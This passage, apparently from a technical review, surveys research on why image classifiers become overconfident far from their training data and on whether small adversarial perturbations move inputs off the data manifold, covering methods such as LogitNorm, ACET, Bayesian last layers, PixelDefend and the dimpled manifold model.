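The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image can move only a short way along the ray. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then reduced every pixel value above the maximum to the maximum. The networks' confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

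Multiplying uniformly random pixel values by 8.1 pushes about 88% of them above the maximum, so cutting those back to the maximum leaves a mostly white image with scattered specks. This image is valid, but the evidence that networks are confident about it comes from experiments, since the theorem does not guarantee it.

The theorem also does not explain why small perturbations fool networks. Changing each pixel of a photograph by 0.007 does not move it into the outer regions. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument also relies on networks being close to affine, but it concerns the combined effect of many tiny changes to an ordinary image.

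The theorem also does not predict what happens on most natural unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that as images and text became less like the training data, the predictions of many networks moved towards a constant. For classifiers, this constant was close to the class frequencies in the training data, which is the best prediction possible without seeing the input. The pattern held across eight datasets, including rotated, noisy and sketched images, and for both convolutional networks and a small transformer, but it did not hold for adversarial inputs.

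Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the inner layers. After training, the weights respond most to the few directions that familiar inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs mostly point in other directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output closely matched the class frequencies.

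This is compatible with the ReLU theorem. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covers inputs of limited length, where the shrinking comes from a change of direction, whereas Hein and colleagues keep the direction fixed and increase the length without limit. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the logits, so if an unfamiliar direction produces only a hundredth of the usual signal, making the input a hundred times longer brings the signal back to its usual size.

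When a network's predictions drift towards the class frequencies in its training data, its confidence falls only if the classes are fairly balanced. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls towards 0.10. A spam filter trained on mail that is 95% legitimate would drift towards a confidence of 0.95 that a message is legitimate.

### Normalisation layers and attention

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them, and their effect on far-away inputs depends on the type. Layer normalisation takes the values that one input produces in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 10, 20 and 30. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the logits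 of a network with layer normalisation stay bounded, so its confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. This assumes that no connection bypasses the normalisation layer.

Batch normalisation does not give the same protection. At test time, it rescales values using averages saved from training. Because these are fixed, the network is still affine in each region and its logits can still grow without limit.

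*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict numbers and are trained until they converge. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions whose average over random starting weights grows without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps that average within a bound that depends on the training data. The proof relies on how training proceeds. The paper also shows that no such bound holds across all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, even with layer normalisation.

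They found the same pattern in networks of ordinary size. They trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On the small proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained about 60% of the variation and a network without it explained about 58%. On the larger ones, the figures were 50% and 31%.

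A bounded logit gap can still be large. A gap of 10 between two classes gives a confidence of 0.99995. Layer normalisation therefore prevents unlimited growth in confidence but does not make a classifier uncertain. Ziomek and colleagues also say that a stable prediction can still be wrong.

Less is known about attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. Attention multiplies together quantities computed from the input, so a transformer is not piecewise affine and the ReLU theorem does not cover it. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to a broad class of infinitely wide networks, which can include attention if the network starts with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. The bound limits only the size of the output, and it is still unknown whether trained transformers of ordinary size become suitably uncertain far from their data.

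### Losses that reward large margins

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, also contributes to overconfidence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, so, as Guo and colleagues had noted, a network can lower it by raising its confidence in answers that are already right. With two classes, the loss on a correct answer is 0.127 when the logit gap is 2, 0.018 when the gap is 4, and 0.0003 when it is 8.

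Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that the effect extends to unfamiliar images. As they trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average size of its logits grew both on CIFAR-10 images and on images of house numbers, which it never trained on.

They then changed the loss to remove the reward for size. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logits by their own length during training:

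$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y / (\tau \|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k / (\tau \|z\|)}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is a constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling all the logits now leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can improve only by changing their relative sizes.

Wei and colleagues changed only the loss, keeping the network design and the detection rule the same. FPR95 fell from 50.3% to 8.0% on house numbers and from 49.5% to 15.7% on average across six unfamiliar datasets. This is good evidence that the loss is a cause of the problem. The gains were smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, and from only 81.1% to 80.2% on photographs of places.

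The ReLU theorem applies to networks trained with LogitNorm, because Wei and colleagues normalise the logits only during training and compute confidence from the original ones, which still grow along a ray.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried to make networks uncertain about noise. They made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixel values at random, then blurred them and restored the contrast. Their simpler method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), fills half of each training batch with these images and penalises the network for any confidence above $1/K$ on them.

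ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, and then trains the network to be uncertain about the altered image. The full objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\ \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on the training images, $z$ is now a noise image, $u$ is its altered version and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. CEDA is the case $\varepsilon = 0$. For ACET, Hein and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and searched for each $u$ with 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

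The table gives mean confidences for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues tested the networks on adversarially adjusted noise, using a stronger, 200-step search within the same budget.

| Input | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarially adjusted noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
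| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA works perfectly on noise but fails almost completely on noise that an attacker has adjusted. It lowers confidence on the noise images it samples, but a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and no sample can cover every way an attacker might change them. ACET lowers confidence at the worst point it can find around each noise image, which makes it much harder for an attacker who starts from noise to produce a confident prediction. On adjusted noise, ACET's AUROC was 0.999, compared with 0.032 for CEDA. However, the test used the same type of attack and the same budget as the training, so it does not show how ACET would do against a different type of attack.

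Neither method helped with CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does.

ACET also lowered confidence on ordinary adversarial examples, although it had never trained on any, but not by enough to detect them. Its AUROC was 0.512, little better than guessing, compared with 0.034 for the standard network. An AUROC near 0.5 means that an adversarial example received higher confidence than a real photograph about half the time. Average confidence was still much lower on adversarial examples, at 0.633, than on real photographs, at 0.948. Some adversarial examples must therefore have had very low confidence, while many others scored as high as real photographs or higher. The FPR95 was 59%. ACET did better on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.778, and worse on CIFAR-100, with 0.267.

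Hein and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from CEDA or ACET, but *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports larger losses. On CIFAR-10, test error was 5.79% with standard training, 6.87% with ACET and 8.55% with CEDA. The paper's new method had a test error of 7.52%. It also trains on half ordinary and half artificial images, but places the artificial ones near boundaries it finds in the data.

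An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so it too becomes certain far enough along a ray. ACET raised the median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### A Bayesian last layer

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the architecture could remove overconfidence far from the training data. Later fixes change how a network converts its internal values into a confidence score, and several come with a proof.

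Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, although other values might fit the data almost as well. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, argue that ignoring this uncertainty is the main cause of certainty far from the data. They keep the trained network but replace the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. The more slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from those values, the less the data constrain the weights and the wider the distribution is. They then average the network's predictions over this distribution.

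For two classes, let $\phi$ be the values entering the last layer, $\mu$ the mean weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes the spread. The averaged confidence is approximately $\sigma(|s|)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ and

$$s = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}.$$

When $\phi$ grows, the top of the fraction grows in proportion, and eventually so does the bottom, so $s$ levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limiting confidence is at most

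$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain.

This limit is always below 1, but it can still be high. For a single weight with mean 1, confidence levels off at 0.83 if the standard deviation is 1, and at 0.9997 if it is 0.2.

The method mostly worked well in the experiments. A network that separated two CIFAR-10 classes assigned an average confidence of 98.9% to noise multiplied by 100. Temperature scaling lowered this to 97.6% and left the AUROC at 0.113, because it cannot change the ranking of inputs when there are only two classes. The Bayesian last layer lowered the confidence to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%, and raised the AUROC to 0.995. Predictions for the full CIFAR-10 test set took only slightly longer with it, 1.7 seconds instead of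 1.2.

The proof covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the method cut a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but an MNIST network's average confidence stayed at 99.9%.

In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) traced the remaining confidence to the rate at which uncertainty grows. In a Bayesian ReLU network, the mean logit grows in proportion to distance and its variance grows with the square of distance, so the ratio $s$ levels off. They added a random term, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of distance. With this term, $s$ shrinks like one over the square root of distance, and every class probability tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes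 $K$. The proof uses two standard approximations to the averaged prediction.

The basic version of this term has little effect near the data. To help with more realistic unfamiliar images, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the network's inner layers. With tuning on noise images, this reduced average FPR95 from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST but only from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10.

### Density models and a "none of these" class

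Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, reached the same limit of $1/K$ without a Bayesian network. They fit one density model to familiar images and a broader one to a large collection of other images. The final prediction mixes the classifier's output with equal probabilities for all classes, and the equal probabilities get more weight as the broader model's fit to the input improves relative to the first model's. Far from the training data, the broader model always fits better, so the prediction approaches equal probabilities. The method can also certify low confidence throughout a small ball around a given input.

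Rashid and colleagues instead gave the network an extra "none of these" class. An ordinary extra class is not enough, because its logit is one more affine function along the ray and may lose to the others. Rashid and colleagues made it grow faster by squaring the features:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, G_i(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0,$$

where $G_i(x)$ are the values entering the last layer. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to these values, so the extra logit eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues proved that no original class can approach a probability of 1 along a ray, whatever the network before the last layer. For ReLU networks, they also proved that the extra class wins far enough out in almost every direction.

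The guarantee does not specify how far from the data this happens. Suppose the earlier network with logits $2x$ and $1 - x$ gets an extra logit of $0.1x^2 - 2$. The extra class becomes the most probable once $x$ passes about 21, but at $x = 10$ the network still gives cat a probability of 0.99999. To make the extra class useful closer to the data, Rashid and colleagues trained it on 300,000 assorted images.

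On noise multiplied by 10,000, a standard CIFAR-10 network accepted every input at the FPR95 threshold, and the new method accepted none. A network with an ordinary extra class accepted 20% on average over five training runs, with a reported error of 20 points. These figures would result if one run accepted every input and the other four accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, squaring the features made little difference. Average FPR95 was 6.0% with the squared features and 5.7% with the ordinary extra class, compared with 51.1% for the standard network.

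## Whether small perturbations leave the data distribution, from 2018

The ReLU theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, but most adversarial examples lie very close to a real photograph. An image can be close to a photograph yet still be one no camera would produce. If adversarial examples are like that, they are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and a system could in principle detect them and abstain (decline to answer or pass the case to a person). If they are ordinary images that the model happens to get wrong, checking for unfamiliar inputs will not help.

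Both sides of this dispute assume that real data lie on a low-dimensional set called the data manifold. A small colour image might have 3,072 pixel values, and almost every combination of them looks like television static. Photographs of trucks differ in comparatively few ways, such as viewpoint, colour and background, so they occupy a tiny, curved part of the space of possible images. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds something that real photographs lack.

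### PixelDefend

Szegedy and colleagues had only guessed that adversarial examples have low probability. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured it with PixelCNN, a generative model that estimates the probability of an image by predicting each pixel value from the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

They trained the model on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs and ranked each new image against the $N$ training images by the probability the model assigned it. If $T$ training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. With 50,000 training images, an image that outranks only 499 of them has a p-value of 0.01. Ordinary test photographs had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. Images with pixel values altered by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale had much lower p-values for all four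 attacks used to produce them.

Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift, but their own control is evidence against this. Random noise of the same size also pushed images into the low-probability region, yet it lowered accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while the strongest attack reduced it to zero. Leaving the distribution was therefore not enough to cause the errors, and the direction of the change mattered much more.

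Song and colleagues built a defence, PixelDefend, to move each image back toward the data distribution before classifying it. It goes through the pixel values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 steps of it. This raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. They also tried to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together, but the gradient vanished while passing back through the long purification process.

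Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by approximating the gradient. Their attack runs the real purifier on the image but computes the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler, differentiable function. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by PixelDefend to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

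PixelCNN may model the real distribution poorly, so the idea that small perturbations leave that distribution could still be true even though the defence was defeated. Athalye and colleagues tested the idea more directly on Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative model can produce. They searched the generator's outputs and found images that looked like the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged. The real version was imprecise enough to alter them, and a second attack that allowed for this succeeded only 45% of the time.

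### Directions without training signal

A thin manifold gives a classifier no reason to behave well away from it, and the arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model. Let the score be $s = w \cdot x$. Each training step, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, x,$$

which is a multiple of the training image $x$. If all the images lie in a flat subspace of 20 dimensions, every update lies in it too. In the other 3,052 directions, the weights keep their random starting values. They have no effect on any training or test image, so neither the loss nor the test accuracy reveals them.

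An attacker can still use the untrained part of $w$. Suppose an image has a score of 1 and the trained part of $w$ has length 1, so that the boundary is 1 away within the subspace. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the untrained part of $w$ has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3052} = 5.5$. The nearest point on the boundary is then only $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 5.5^2} = 0.18$ away, in a direction that points almost entirely off the manifold.

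A penalty on large weights would gradually remove the untrained part of the weights. Real photographs also vary slightly in every direction, so most directions have a weak training signal rather than none. A weak signal can itself make the network easier to attack. If images vary by only 0.01 in some direction and the network uses that direction to separate a few training examples by a score of 1, the direction needs a weight of 100. An attacker who moves an image by 0.02 in that direction then shifts the score by 2. In 2016 Tanay and Griffin described the result as boundary tilting, in which the decision boundary leans towards the data along directions of low variance.

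Their analysis covered only linear classifiers. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a similar picture for deep networks. The manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet in a room, with clusters of cat and guacamole images scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues argue that the decision boundary lies almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamoles, rather than forming the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

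In their account, the boundary starts in a random position, and each correction for a misclassified example mostly pushes it towards the sheet. Within a few passes through the data it lies close to the sheet, and it then slowly forms dimples around the examples. Shallow dimples are easier to learn, and a network can still be confident with them if its logits change steeply in the perpendicular direction. For example, a logit gap of 4 at an image 0.1 from the boundary means the gap grows by 40 per unit of distance. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short perpendicular step. The step looks like noise because it is almost unrelated to the direction in which real images of guacamole lie.

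Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on data lying on a line in a plane and on a plane in three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly in the first few training passes and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, so the boundary had less distance to cover in the clinging phase than in the small examples.

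Shamir and colleagues also approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split adversarial changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was nearly enough to change the answer by itself, while the part along the manifold barely affected the logits. Some of this difference arose because the part along the manifold was much smaller. Attacks forced to stay entirely on the manifold needed far larger changes, and these had a visible meaning, such as recolouring an aeroplane and shortening its wings to make a bird. They left open why adversarial examples made for one network also fool others.

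### Images from a known generator

Nobody knows the true manifold of natural photographs, so two groups built datasets whose manifold they knew exactly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They ran standard attacks on a classifier, then looked for the image closest to each adversarial example that this process could have produced. It was almost always the original letter, so the attacks had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

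Most random changes would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. If a manifold has 10 dimensions and the image has 784 pixels, on average only 1.3% of the squared length of a random change lies along the manifold. The right angle confirms that adversarial examples leave the manifold, but it does not explain why they cause errors when random noise mostly does not. PixelDefend's low probabilities do not explain this either.

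Stutz and colleagues then searched for errors on the manifold by changing the generator's settings instead of the pixels. They required the true label to stay the most probable one. Such errors existed but were significantly harder to find, and they involved changes a person would recognise, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Training on them improved accuracy on ordinary test images, so Stutz and colleagues classed them as generalisation errors, the kind any imperfect model makes on new data.

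Kindermans and Staats (2022) ran the most informative test of this kind in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Each image shows a single curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a group of settings and can recompute the correct answer after any change to them. Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million of these images without repeating any.

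| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Attack on the pixels, $\ell_2$ budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Most effective attack on the generator's settings | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels after training with pixel noise | 92.84% |

The budgets in the second and third rows are in different units, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of attack on the settings, and none reduced accuracy below 94.8%. The last row is stronger evidence. Adding noise to the training images thickens the manifold until it includes the small perturbations, and this removed 92% of the successful attacks. Most of the remaining errors were on curves close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also struggle to see whether the curve crosses itself.

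This is good evidence that a network with almost unlimited clean data fails mainly because attacks move inputs off the data manifold. The explanation applies only partly to photographs, since noise training works much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats expected noise training to become harder as images grow. When they doubled the width and height of their images and doubled the allowed perturbation to match, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52% even with noise training.

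### Errors on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that a small perturbation can cause a misclassification without moving the input off the data manifold. Their dataset, known as Adversarial Spheres, has two classes that lie on concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, so neither sphere has low-probability regions.

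The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. Then they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), pulling the point back onto its sphere after each step. They found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

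Gilmer and colleagues proved that rare errors have to be close by. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one error in ten million. It holds for every model, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Even if all the errors sit in a single cap around one pole, a cap containing 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. The networks they trained came close to the limit, so their errors were about as far away as their error rates allowed.

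A simpler network showed how a model can be both accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples. It classifies a point by comparing a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, with 1, and it is perfect only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread over all the coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. If the average is 0.8 and one coefficient is 1.2, the network classifies almost every random point correctly, but it misclassifies a point on that coefficient's axis, where the sum is 1.2. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside the permitted range, yet the estimated error rate was only $10^{-20}$. With 50 million points, the network learned a perfect solution, which had no adversarial examples.

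The most important difference here between the spheres and photographs is the number of directions that lead off the data manifold. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has only one, because its surface is 499-dimensional, while images have thousands. The experiment shows that adversarial examples can exist on the manifold, but it does not measure how many of the adversarial examples found in practice lie on it.

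Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure whether small perturbations move photographs off the data distribution. When they restricted an attack on a CIFAR-10 network to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, accuracy fell from 92% to 12%. When they restricted it to the 500 directions of least variation, accuracy fell to 22%. Attacks along the data did slightly more damage than attacks away from it, which is the opposite of what the dimpled manifold model predicts. But a flat space of 500 dimensions is far larger than the set of real photographs, so many of these "on-manifold" images were probably off the true manifold too.

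Xiao and colleagues also used a generative model to attack networks, changing the model's settings instead of the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks after different kinds of training.

| Training | No attack | Attack on pixels | Attack through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Adversarial, pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial, generator attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
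| Adversarial, both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Training against one type of attack gave little protection against the other, so the two types exploit largely different weaknesses. The comparison is uneven, however, because the generator attacks can change the pixels much more.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kindermans and Staats, who found that on-manifold attacks hardly affected their network. The amount of data may explain the difference. Their network was trained on 66 million simple images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. A network that gets 8% of test photographs wrong has many on-manifold errors for an attacker to find.

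### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial changes contain real information about the class. Images have many faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label. Classifiers learn to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

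Their main evidence was an experiment with false labels, which Shamir and colleagues retell with two classes. The researchers trained one network to tell cats from guacamole, then used it to alter every image slightly until it classified each cat as guacamole and each guacamole as a cat. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered images alone, labelled with the first network's wrong answers. Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person, yet the second network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, labelling many real cats as cats. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must have contained something that also distinguishes real cats from real guacamole.

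Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a small distance $\varepsilon$ below each cat and $\varepsilon$ above each guacamole. The attack moves the cats down by $2\varepsilon$ and the guacamoles up by $2\varepsilon$. The second network's boundary first follows the sheet of displaced images, then forms a dimple of depth $\varepsilon$ to pass above the lowered cats, which are now labeled "guacamole". The boundary is then $\varepsilon$ below the original cats, almost exactly where the first network's boundary ran.

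In this account, the second network needs only a boundary that follows the data closely, not hidden features of real cats. The experiment fits both explanations. Shamir and colleagues consider them complementary, with the fragile features corresponding to directions off the manifold. The explanations differ on adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues' account implies that it makes a network learn different features, while the dimpled manifold model implies that the network keeps nearly the same boundary with deeper dimples.

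### Ordinary errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected adversarial examples to errors on images with random noise added. If a classifier misclassifies some noisy copies of an image, the nearest error can be much closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per pixel value causes an error with probability $\mu$. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and in any single direction that component also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The distance from the image to the boundary is therefore

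$$d = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is $0.1 \times 2.326 = 0.23$ away. A typical noise vector in 3,072 dimensions is much longer, at $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.5$, because it has a small component in every dimension. An attacker who moves straight toward the nearest error needs a change only about 1/24 as long.

| Errors in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ | Distance to the nearest error |
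|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a change of up to 1.74 in $\ell_2$ length, which is more than any distance in the table. By this calculation, even a small loss of accuracy in noise, such as the fall from 92% to 87% in PixelDefend's noise control, is a sign that errors are very close.

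A curved boundary could be further from the clean image than the formula gives. The general theorem, which Kindermans and Staats also use, doesn't require a flat boundary because it measures distances from typical noisy versions of the image instead of from the clean image. The errors are also widespread, since Ford and colleagues found many among the noisy versions of most CIFAR-10 test images, even with networks trained on noise.

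In this account, an adversarial example is the nearest error in a large set, and random noise also produces errors from that set. This explains why the random noise used as a control in PixelDefend did so little damage, and why a small change in the right direction does so much more. It does not fully settle whether small perturbations leave the data distribution, because noisy images are also a shift away from clean training photographs.

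### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (March 2026) studied the set of images that a network accepts as members of a class, rather than the manifold of real images. They define a class's perceptual manifold as all inputs that the network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the confidence, keep pixel values within their permitted range, and stop when the confidence passes 0.9.

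From up to a million such samples, they estimate an effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Four equal variances give an effective dimension of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6, because most of the variation lies in one direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples of each class had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072. Real photographs of a class had about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by a measure based on distances between neighbouring samples. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class's accepted region fills so much of the space that every image is close to every class.

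They tested this on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had fewer effective dimensions, down to about 250 on average, and their accepted regions were further from random starting points. Samples began to look like the class only where the dimension was lowest.

| Robust accuracy | Effective dimensions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class | Noise |
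| 60% | 289 for horse, 307 for dog | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71% | 80 to 140 for deer, dog and horse | Recognisable for these three classes |

They also tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. They searched for images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" and, as a control, a string of random letters. The required similarity was 0.6, about twice what real photographs usually reach with a simple description. In both cases the samples looked like noise and had more than 135,000 effective dimensions out of 150,528. CLIP therefore gives high scores to a very wide range of noise-like images, even when the text describes nothing.

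The step from many dimensions to short distances is weaker than these figures suggest. The participation ratio ignores size, so a tiny ball in one corner of the space has all 3,072 dimensions and is still far from almost every image. Salvatore and colleagues support the step with a toy model in which the accepted region is an ellipsoid with $d$ of the $D$ available dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

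$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Bigl\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Bigr\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. As $d$ rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. But a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a squared distance of only $3072 \times (8/255)^2 = 3.0$. Even a full-dimensional ellipsoid of the size they chose would usually be out of an attacker's reach.

The argument therefore depends on the distances measured in real networks. These were close to zero for the least robust networks, and starting from photographs instead of noise made them slightly smaller. However, this nearly restates that the networks are not robust, since a network is robust only if the inputs it misclassifies are far from real images.

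The dimension is also not independent evidence. A million samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a search that starts from noise reaches 0.9 confidence after a tiny change, its samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio will necessarily be near 3,060. The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison between networks. Robust networks usually have a confidence of only 60 to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, so 0.9 is a much stricter threshold for them than for a standard network. Salvatore and colleagues have good evidence that confident regions extend far beyond real images and shrink with adversarial training, but less evidence that the dimension of these regions causes adversarial examples.

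### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. They start from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at once. Each active feature slightly activates those it overlaps with, and the network learns a negative constant that cancels the usual amount of this unwanted activation.

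Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If a typical image fully activates three of them, the interference is 0.3, and adding a constant of −0.3 cancels it. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of only 0.2 produces an interference of 1.0, which is enough to switch the cat feature on. If the inputs that activate the features are independent, the attacker's change is also smaller than the one that activates three features fully, with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.4 compared with 1.7.

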